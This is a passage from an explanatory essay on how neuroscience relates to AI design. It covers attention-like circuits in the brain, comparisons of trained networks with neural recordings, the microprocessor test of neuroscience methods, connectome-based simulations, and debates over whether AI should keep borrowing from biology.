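This update is also the attention formula, with the cue as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) says the match is exact only with a single attention head, a β of one divided by the square root of the number of entries in the vector, and projection tables that leave the vectors unchanged. In the example, that β is 0.5, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the result is a blend of the two memories. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the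 early layers of transformers mostly blend in this way. A transformer head may therefore use the formula more for averaging than for recalling a particular memory.

The Hopfield network is a theory of memory, so attention's match with it does not show that attention resembles a measured circuit. The high-capacity versions also seemed to need synapses that join many neurons at once. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, added hidden neurons so that the network needs only ordinary connections between pairs of neurons.

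Each hidden neuron in that design stands for one whole memory, so a thousand memories need a thousand hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, 2026) instead lets hidden neurons represent components that many memories share. Ten hidden neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and all of these can become stable memories if there are enough visible neurons. But the newer design gives up the winner-take-all competition between hidden neurons, which makes it more biologically plausible but less like softmax attention.

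### A transformer that resembles the hippocampus

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) connected attention to the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a certain location. The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, which fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern.

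Whittington and colleagues trained a transformer to predict what it would encounter next as it moved through an environment. For example, it might start at a cat, go north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should predict the cat, although it has never made that move before. They computed the queries and keys only from position and the values only from what was at each position. They also replaced the fixed position markers with a code that the network learned to update after every move.

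After training, some units in the position code resembled grid cells. The units that computed the attention weights resembled place cells, and their preferred locations changed unpredictably between environments, as those of many real place cells do.

Whittington and colleagues base their case on algebra that relates their transformer to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus, and explicitly not on these similarities. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine retrieves a memory by comparing the present position with past positions and using the results to weight what was at each one. With a single retrieval step and some simplifications, this is attention without softmax.

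The algebra shows that two models are related, so its relevance to the brain depends on how well the older model describes the hippocampus. The transformer is also unusual because its attention compares only positions, while attention in a language model normally compares content too. People with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the cortex might perform a similar calculation with short-term memories, but they have no circuit evidence for this.

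### How neurons and astrocytes could compute attention

A circuit for attention has to hold many keys and values at once and multiply them by activity that keeps changing. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) proposes one of the most detailed solutions. Astrocytes are cells that wrap around synapses and signal through changes in their calcium level. A single human astrocyte can cover 270,000 to 2 million synapses.

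The proposed circuit has input, hidden and output neurons, with an astrocyte around the synapses between the hidden and output layers. It works in four steps:

1. When a word arrives, its key activates the hidden neurons and its value activates the output neurons. Synapses between neurons that are active together grow stronger, which stores the pairing.
2. The connections from the hidden neurons to the astrocyte also grow stronger, so they accumulate the sum of all the keys.
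3. When the circuit reads from memory, a query activates the hidden neurons. Their signals pass through the strengthened synapses and produce the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query.
4. The same activity raises the astrocyte's calcium in proportion to the total of all the matches. The astrocyte weakens the synapses accordingly, which divides the sum by that total.

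Suppose two stored values are 10 and 2, and their keys match the query with strengths 3 and 1. The synapses deliver 3 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 32. The astrocyte divides this by 3 + 1 = 4, giving an output of 8. This is the weighted average that attention would produce with weights 0.75 and 0.25.

The match strengths must also approximate the exponentials in softmax. Kozachkov and colleagues do this with suitable activation functions and a wide hidden layer. When the layer had 5 to 10 times as many neurons as a token's vector has entries, the circuit's output was very similar to a transformer's. They also copied weights from trained language and image models into the circuit, and with enough hidden neurons, the simulated astrocyte closely followed the softmax totals.

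These simulations confirm the mathematics, but a brain would also have to change its synapses quickly enough. People speak several words a second, and the circuit must store each one. Astrocytes can respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, and some changes in the connections between neurons begin that quickly. But when Kozachkov and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had observed connections from neurons to astrocytes changing in under a second. They thought the limits of calcium imaging might be the reason.

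Kozachkov and colleagues show that an inhibitory neuron could do the circuit's division in place of the astrocyte. They consider this less plausible because such inhibition, as in cortical gates, may subtract rather than divide.

Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing the astrocyte version by training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task and comparing activity in the animal's hippocampus with activity in the transformer. If silencing the hippocampal astrocytes left the similarity unchanged, that would be evidence against their hypothesis. But researchers cannot yet silence astrocytes selectively and reversibly. And if the similarity did change, the result would be hard to interpret, because astrocytes also help to regulate blood flow and clear debris, and disrupting either could change neural activity.

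Recording calcium around the relevant synapses would test the mechanism more directly. Suppose an animal has stored one item that matches a cue, then stores four more that match it equally well. The calcium response to the cue should become five times as large, and each item's contribution to the output should fall to a fifth. Blocking the rise in calcium should remove the division but leave the stored items in place. If calcium did not rise in proportion to the total match between the cue and the stored items, the proposal would be wrong for that circuit.

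A later model, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, can shift smoothly between transformer attention and a high-capacity Hopfield memory. So evidence that astrocytes help animals remember would not be enough to show that astrocytes compute attention.

### Keys in the hippocampus, queries in the cortex

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that the hippocampus stores keys, which help the brain find memories and tell them apart, while the neocortex stores values, which hold the content. This broader claim does not depend on the exact attention formula.

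Some of their evidence comes from a study of forgetting, in which Berens and colleagues taught people to associate words with locations. Over time, people recalled fewer of the locations, but those they did recall were as accurate as before. This suggests that the memories had become harder to find rather than gradually fading. People can also judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as one would expect if the brain can match a query to a key without retrieving the value.

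Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze only in that setting, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original setting restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues interpret this reminder as a precise cue that activates the right key.

These findings are consistent with the brain using separate processes to find a memory and to store its content, but they do not specifically support transformer attention. Researchers had proposed that the hippocampus acts as an index decades before transformers existed. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof that an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs and errors. If the key-value description fits such a simple network, finding that it also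 fits the brain gives engineers little help in choosing a design.

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, map transformer attention onto the layers of the neocortex. In their account, queries arrive in the top layer as feedback from other areas, keys travel sideways between neighbouring columns of cortex, and values rise from layer 4 to the layers above it. They offer this as an analogy and do not claim that the cortex computes the transformer's equations.

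Unlike many such analogies, this one comes with testable predictions. A change of context should affect the layers that receive feedback more than the incoming signal in layer 4. Neurons in one column should respond alike to simple stimuli but less alike to complex scenes. Separate channels of activity should link different sets of columns. König and Negrello say that finding none of these patterns would seriously challenge their proposal.

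Finding that context affects some layers more than others would not confirm the theory, because other theories of feedback also predict this. The theory's prediction about timing is more specific. Signals that reflect the match between query and key should come first, then competition through inhibition, and then a change in how values are transmitted.

These proposals show that biological parts could compute something like attention. But theorists have found a place for it in the hippocampus, in astrocytes and in the layers of the cortex so easily that this seems a weak test of whether the brain uses it. No proposal for transformer attention has evidence comparable to that for dopamine, where researchers recorded a signal that rose and fell when the theory predicted and then changed learning by manipulating the neurons.

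### Fitting networks to brain recordings

Researchers also compare trained networks with brains directly, without first proposing a circuit. They show the same pictures to an animal and a network, fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activations to a neuron's responses to some of the pictures, and test that sum on the rest. If the neuron's responses to three test pictures are 10, 20 and 30, and the predictions are 14, 20 and 22, the network explains 60 per cent of the variance.

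That was about the best result for the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, when Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield reviewed the subject in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020). But networks that were substantially worse at classifying images explained only 5 per cent less. In a brain-imaging comparison, trained networks predicted activity only 5 to 10 per cent better than untrained ones in most visual regions.

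An untrained network has random weights and cannot recognise anything, so learning cannot explain most of the fit. Even with random weights, a convolutional network filters and pools neighbouring parts of the image. The fitting procedure can also draw on many units. A high score may therefore reflect the network's architecture and the flexibility of the fit more than any similarity in what the network and the brain have learned.

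Another method, representational similarity analysis, measures which pairs of pictures produce similar activity in the brain and checks whether the same pairs do so in the network. It is a stricter test because it doesn't fit a weighted sum, but Saxe and colleagues warn that much of the agreement may come from a few obvious distinctions, such as whether a picture shows a face or a living thing.

Comparing model designs can be more informative than a single score. Saxe and colleagues report that recurrent connections improve the fit to brain recordings, especially for difficult images and for the later part of a neuron's response, the two cases where feedback loops should matter most.

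The vectors that a transformer produces can also be used to predict activity in the brain's language areas. These comparisons do not include the steps that produce the vectors, so a good fit does not show that the language areas compare queries with keys or take weighted averages of values.

### The dispute over grid cells

A network trained on a task, without any fitting to brain data, sometimes develops units that resemble recorded neurons. Several groups trained networks on path integration, in which an animal tracks its position from its own speed and direction, and reported units that resembled grid cells. This suggested that grid cells arise because the brain has to solve the same problem.

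In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged that conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with many different settings, and the networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units. The units appeared when the researchers carefully chose and tuned the output that the network had to produce, such as the activity of simulated place cells that respond strongly at the centre of a region and are suppressed around it. Even then, the units lacked important properties of real grid cells.

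Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defended the trained networks in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They explained mathematically why hexagonal patterns appear when firing rates cannot be negative and the output has a suitable form. They also reported that trained models fitted neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models.

This defence explains when grid-like units appear, but it also means that path integration alone is not enough to produce them. The dispute is then about whether the extra conditions hold in the brain. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that real grid cells probably have a different origin. Path integration could still be one of several causes, and other theorists have obtained more realistic patterns by combining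 it with a need to represent position efficiently.

The same caution applies to the grid-like units in Whittington and colleagues' transformer. Their algebraic argument does not depend on those units, which is one reason it is better evidence than the units' resemblance to grid cells.

### Objections to networks as models of vision

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a related objection in 2022 about networks that recognise objects. They argued that scores on collections of photographs do not reveal which features produce a good prediction. Suppose the animals in a collection are furry and the vehicles are smooth. A network that relies on texture could then predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape, because texture and shape vary together in the photographs.

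Controlled experiments can reveal differences between networks and people. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people usually saw a cat, while many standard networks of the time classified it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues reviewed a wide range of such psychological findings and concluded that the networks explained almost none of them. Saxe and colleagues had also noted that networks made different everyday errors, confusing dogs with guitars, which people and monkeys could easily tell apart.

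Some researchers replied that neural networks can express many hypotheses, so one network's failure does not refute the whole approach. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, a network's success at predicting recordings is evidence for its own combination of architecture, training task and data, not for the general claim that deep learning resembles vision.

Other defenders argued that a theory of vision must predict the response to any image, which few psychological theories attempt. They proposed adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks that contain brain recordings. This would answer much of the objection, because a network would then have to predict both how neurons respond to ordinary photographs and what happens when experimenters separate shape from texture.

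## How much neuroscience can say about which details matter

Researchers could set shape against texture because they already suspected that people and networks relied on them differently. Neuroscientists studying an unfamiliar circuit often have no such alternatives to compare, so they use general methods, such as recording activity, damaging parts and mapping connections, and look for patterns in the results. Engineers deciding which details of the brain to copy depend on these methods to identify the important ones. Researchers can test whether the methods do this by trying them on a system that people already understand.

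The idea goes back to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked half-seriously whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the story. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, but Lazebnik's biologist would get a hundred radios, cut a transistor out of each and note which ones made a strange buzz.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

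Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used an exact simulation of the chip, which was possible because other people had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation, treated each game as a behaviour, and counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They could record every transistor at once without noise, which nobody can yet do with all the neurons of any animal.

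Electrical engineers know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, whose adders consist of simple logic gates. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience analyses would lead to this description.

The researchers first tested the effects of damage by jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game. No transistor is specialised for a game, though these results could be misread as evidence of "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, a transistor might carry the 1 from one column of an addition to the next. Jamming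 it would stop only the games that need that carry while starting up.

Recordings were just as misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual neuron responds to some stimuli more than others. Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also averaged the activity in different regions of the chip and found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. The gamma rhythms that often strengthen when an animal pays attention could be by-products too, and their resemblance to a signalling mechanism is not enough to show otherwise.

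Other methods gave partly correct results. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. However, Jonas and Kording recognised these patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

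### Whether the test was fair

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some neuroscientists welcomed the study and others thought it attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. They also rewire themselves as they learn, so they have no separate software. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and said the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

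The differences Sejnowski points out between the brain and the chip are real, but most of them make the brain harder to study. The brain's spare circuits can hide the effect of damage, and it is harder to measure because it changes as it learns. The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor and no randomness. Anyone who thinks the same analyses work better on brains therefore needs to explain why. One possible reason is that brain areas specialise more than regions of a chip do, so what a cell responds to most strongly may reveal more about its function. Jonas and Kording accept that this makes recording these responses easier to justify in the brain, although they suspect that the specialisation is partly an illusion.

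Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes the separate point that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, the kind of description Jonas and Kording were looking for may not exist for the brain, and failing to find one would be weaker evidence against the methods.

The chip experiments also lacked controls that good neuroscientists use. In a typical attention experiment, researchers keep the image the same and change only the cue. Jonas and Kording never ran a program that isolated one operation, such as addition, and they observed only the first ten seconds of each game. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Their study is a good test of collecting large amounts of data and searching it for patterns, but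 a much weaker test of experiments that distinguish between two hypotheses, like the one in which Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial prediction error in rats.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trying the tools on artificial networks instead of a chip. These networks have more in common with brains, and researchers can still record or change any part of them. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. They can check an explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment on the network. However, a successful prediction does not reveal what the explanation leaves out, whereas comparing an explanation with a diagram of the chip would.

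Some of neuroscience's tools have done badly when tested on artificial networks. Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Lindsay reviews studies of artificial networks in which this selectivity mattered far less than expected, and in some cases networks with more selective units performed worse. Another study found that representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which stimuli produce similar activity in them, is sensitive to features of a network that have nothing to do with its function. Researchers who rely on selectivity or representational similarity to choose which features of the brain to copy could easily choose the wrong ones.

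### What a wiring map leaves out

Simulating the chip required its wiring map, but it also required knowing exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists rarely know the equivalent for a neuron.

Biologists published a map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, covering roughly 300 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical junctions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempts since then to build a working model. The best models now crawl realistically and respond to simple sensory signals, but they don't yet reproduce everything a worm can do, which includes finding its preferred temperature and learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

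A wiring map does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how quickly it acts. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these properties directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms while recording the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the worm's wiring map.

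Pairs for which the model predicted a strong response did tend to respond more, so the map was informative. But the overall agreement was poor, and by a standard measure the model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response. When Randi and colleagues fitted the connection strengths and signs to the measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

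Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the wiring map. Some of these signals act in less than a second, so they are not only a slow background influence. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, which may have affected the numbers. Even so, the wiring map could not have shown this kind of signalling.

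Chemicals that carry signals between cells with no synapse clearly matter for predicting the worm's neural activity, but that doesn't mean an engineer should copy them. An artificial network can do the same job with an ordinary connection. Spreading chemicals might be worth imitating for another reason, for instance if they let one signal adjust many cells at once, but this needs a separate test.

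According to Zanichelli and colleagues, which biological details a faithful model of a brain needs is a "central, unresolved question". Their candidates include electrical junctions, particular proteins and the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity. They recommend testing this experimentally by measuring structure, activity and molecules together in small animals. That would show what a model needs to behave like a worm's brain through the same mechanisms, whereas an engineer needs to know what a system requires to do a useful job.

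### The fly and mouse maps

Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms. In 2024 FlyWire, a project that combines automatic tracing with human correction, published a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and elsewhere published a map of a male's complete central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The male map includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, so researchers can follow pathways from the senses through the brain to the muscles.

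These maps work best when combined with an idea of what a circuit is for. In 2024 Mason McGill and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in videos. The network's activity matched recordings from living flies responding to motion. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, they have since connected the nerve-cord map to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of touch-sensitive bristles. When the simulated fly turned, neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord produced activity similar to that in real flies, and activating those neurons made the simulated fly turn.

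Realistic movement alone is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two others connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The trained network evidently made up for using the wrong animal's brain, so it could also make up for errors in a model of the fly's own brain.

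The release of the male map also led to popular videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code was available and found that most did not show a full path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single piece of music and could not play others, because it made little use of what it saw.

The fly's sense of direction is a better example of what a map can add. In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, Pisokas (2021) analysed a circuit in which a patch of activity moves from one group of neurons to the next as the fly turns, and continues to follow the fly's heading in the dark. Theorists had already proposed a circuit with this behaviour, the ring attractor, to explain cells in rats that signal which way the head points. In a ring attractor, neighbouring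 neurons excite each other and neurons on opposite sides inhibit each other, so only one patch of activity survives.

Similar behaviour did not prove that the fly had a ring, so Pisokas worked through the anatomy one type of neuron at a time and merged neurons with equivalent connections. This left a ring of eight repeating units, which differed from the standard theory in some notable ways. To decide which neurons he could merge, he relied on recordings of where the patches appear. Someone with the same anatomical data who didn't know that the circuit tracks direction would have had less reason to simplify it this way.

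In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Such maps should help to test circuit models of gating and attention, because they show which cells an inhibitory neuron contacts. They cannot show whether the inhibition subtracts from those cells' responses or divides them, or whether the animal learned to use it as a gate. Electron microscopy, the usual method, also reveals little about the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves.

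### Networks whose every weight is known

Researchers have a complete map of a language model's connections, which neuroscientists lack for the brain. The Transmitter points out that knowing every connection in ChatGPT has not led to any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. Scale is part of the problem. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares the 6502 chip with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose 175 billion parameters are about 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip.

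Engineers also design a chip's parts for particular jobs, whereas a language model acquires its methods during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers therefore study trained models with methods much like those they use on brains. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum of a model's internal activity can predict some property of a text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Brain-imaging researchers use the same method under a different name. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it.

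So far, these methods explain only a limited range of abilities, prompts or individual units, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. But complete access helps when researchers have a definite hypothesis. Traylor and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the keys in their small transformer worked as a gate, though a good hypothesis was much easier to find because they had designed the task themselves.

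Some neuroscientists conclude that the field should stop looking for a simple account of what trained networks and brains compute. Lindsay describes their alternative, which is to study the architecture, learning goal and learning rule that shape a network. This knowledge might be more useful to engineers, because they choose all three when they build a system. Lindsay still thinks it should be possible to describe a network more briefly than by listing all its weights, and expects the same of the brain.

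### What exactly is attention?

Even perfect measurements would not tell engineers how to copy attention if researchers disagree about what it is. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. *No one knows what attention is*, a 2019 paper by Bernhard Hommel and colleagues, argues that the word has too many meanings, and that researchers use it both for the behaviour they want to explain and for the process that is supposed to explain it. If a monkey detects a faint light better after a cue, saying that the monkey was attending explains nothing unless there is evidence of attention besides the better detection.

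The Transmitter defines attention as selectively adjusting how information is processed, according to expectations or voluntary control. By this definition, a transformer does not have attention. But psychologists also commonly call it attention when a sudden flash catches someone's eye against their will, and that does not fit the definition well either. A broader definition, such as giving more influence to whatever is most relevant, would include the flash only if "relevant" covered anything conspicuous. It would also include transformers and perhaps search engines.

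Physiology does not settle how to define attention, because attention has several effects on neurons and they don't always occur together. Machine attention resembles biological attention in making items compete, but not in reducing noise. Researchers therefore have to decide which effect they mean before they can ask whether a network has it.

The disagreement matters less when people name the operation instead of saying "attention". Whether attention would improve a network has no definite answer, but a more specific question does, such as whether the network would recognise objects in cluttered pictures more accurately if a second pathway multiplied its features according to the current task. Salehi and colleagues could test something close to this. Researchers still have to choose which operation to test first, and the word "attention" gives them little help with that.

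### Whether data can reveal a principle on their own

Most AI researchers who look to biology say they want its principles, not its anatomical or chemical details. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman thinks this is less reasonable than it sounds. Researchers have to infer principles from data, but every method of analysis is designed to detect a kind of structure that someone chose beforehand, and that choice depends on the theories people already have.

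Gershman adds that the theories have often come from outside biology. Information theory, which engineers developed for communication, led to the idea that neurons encode the world efficiently, and statistical physics led to models of memory such as the Hopfield network. Gershman accepts that inspiration is always loose, since nobody can copy everything, but thinks that "inspiration" means very little unless someone can say which details to transfer, which nobody can do without a computational theory.

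The chip study fits this argument. The method that found six patterns of activity assumed that every transistor's activity is a sum of a few signals that are never negative. Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it made the results easy to interpret. They also wrote that better theories could have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* similarly concludes that the study needed a theory of which structures do which jobs, not more data.

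But neuroscientists have made important discoveries that no theory predicted. Hubel and Wiesel were showing spots of light to a cat when a cell responded vigorously to the moving edge of a glass slide. They had not expected to find cells that respond best to edges. Schultz was not looking for prediction errors in dopamine neurons either, and was surprised to find them.

A weaker form of Gershman's argument can accommodate these cases. Hubel and Wiesel already had the concept of a receptive field and were looking for the stimulus that each cell preferred. Researchers needed a theory before they could identify the firing in Schultz's recordings as a prediction error. Randi and colleagues noticed that signals were travelling outside synapses partly because they had a model of what the wiring should do. People need some expectation to notice that a result is odd, and usually a more detailed theory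 to say what computation it reveals, even if the theory didn't predict the result.

Engineers deciding whether to copy the randomness of synapses need a theory of what the randomness is for. They would build different things depending on whether it serves regularization, energy saving or sampling, and a more accurate measurement of release probability would not by itself be enough to choose between them. The claim that observation depends on theory is useful to engineers when it is this specific. If any expectation counts as a theory, the claim is true by definition and they learn nothing from it.

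Neuroscientists have also helped develop useful theories. McCulloch was a neurophysiologist, and his work with the logician Pitts influenced the design of digital computers. Their 1943 paper was, according to The Transmitter, the only one John von Neumann cited when he set out the architecture that most computers still use, in 1945.

Engineers can try a detail without knowing what it does in the brain. This works for one detail at a time but becomes impractical if details help only in combination, because thirty optional details give more than a billion possible networks. Engineers can build only a few of these, and the obvious way to choose them is to use a theory of what the details do. Even a rough theory might be enough if it works better than choosing at random.

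### Whether AI should keep borrowing

Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that the brain is the only proof that human-level general intelligence is possible, and that the number of possible designs is too large to search blindly. By their standard, neuroscience is useful if it helps engineers find better algorithms, even when the final version works nothing like neurons. Since even a vague influence can meet this standard, it is easy to satisfy, but it is hard to show how much an algorithm owes to neuroscience.

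In 2023, Zador and colleagues called for investment in basic research that combines neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals would have to deal with the physical world as skilfully as real ones. They chose this target because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to develop such abilities and much less time to develop language. Zador had agreed in 2016 that the methods of the time might never explain how the brain computes. That doubt is compatible with the later call for investment, since it can be a reason to fund better methods.

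Passing this test would not show that neuroscience had made the difference. The worm-driven fly, or digital sphinx, is a success for an engineer who wants a machine that walks, but its walking did not depend on having the right brain. Supporters of investment would also need to compare machines that use a finding from neuroscience with equally well-funded machines that do not.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report the views of an August 2025 workshop and base their case on what current systems lack. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years, while language models train for a long period and then keep their weights fixed. Training them continually tends to damage what they learned before. The brain consolidates new memories during sleep with little harm to old ones, and it uses far less energy. Fellous and colleagues would count it as success if studying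 these abilities made AI more capable and efficient and also changed how people understand the brain.

Fellous and colleagues also suggest that general intelligence requires a body, on the grounds that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. This is weak evidence, because those examples also share traits that intelligence may not require, such as eating and sleeping. Their points about memory and energy are more persuasive, since these are specific problems that brains solve well. But neuroscientists may not know how the brain solves a problem, and its solution may not work on a digital chip.

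Gershman thinks the brain is mainly useful to AI as an extra check on algorithms that engineers already have. He does not expect studying it to show them how to build intelligence. He thinks the most important constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, and that engineers' solutions often turn out later to be good models of the brain. To change his mind, he would presumably need to see biological data produce an important algorithm that engineers could not have reached another way, and he doesn't think convolutional networks or temporal-difference learning qualify.

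An essay in The Transmitter predicts that AI and neuroscience will drift apart, as neuroscience and computer science did after von Neumann. Engineers who use digital computers care about whether a system works, and have little reason to restrict themselves to operations that suit neurons. The essay still expects AI to take up useful insights from neuroscience, but suggests that AI may now have more to offer in return. It also cites the enormous energy consumption of transformers as one reason researchers are reconsidering recurrent networks. Supporters of brain-inspired AI think engineers can learn most from biology about energy use.

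Richard Sutton makes a more general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computers became faster. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are far too complex to write into a program, and that researchers should build only the methods that can discover this complexity. He judges a method by whether it keeps improving as more computation becomes available.

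Sutton's argument is a strong objection to copying the brain's finished wiring, which contains what evolution and experience have put there, but a weaker objection to copying how the brain learns. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed while studying animal conditioning, is the kind of general method he recommends. It matters more whether a borrowed detail keeps its advantage when networks with and without it both get more data and computation. Subtractive gates fell further behind as networks grew, while HRM's two modules helped more in a language model than on Sudoku.

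A method for continual learning could satisfy most people on both sides. Suppose neuroscientists identified what protects old memories during sleep, and engineers used the finding to build a language model that learned new facts every day without losing old ones. This would give Fellous and colleagues the ability they want. Sutton would want the method to improve with more computation, and Gershman would ask whether the idea came from brain recordings or from a theory that engineers already had.
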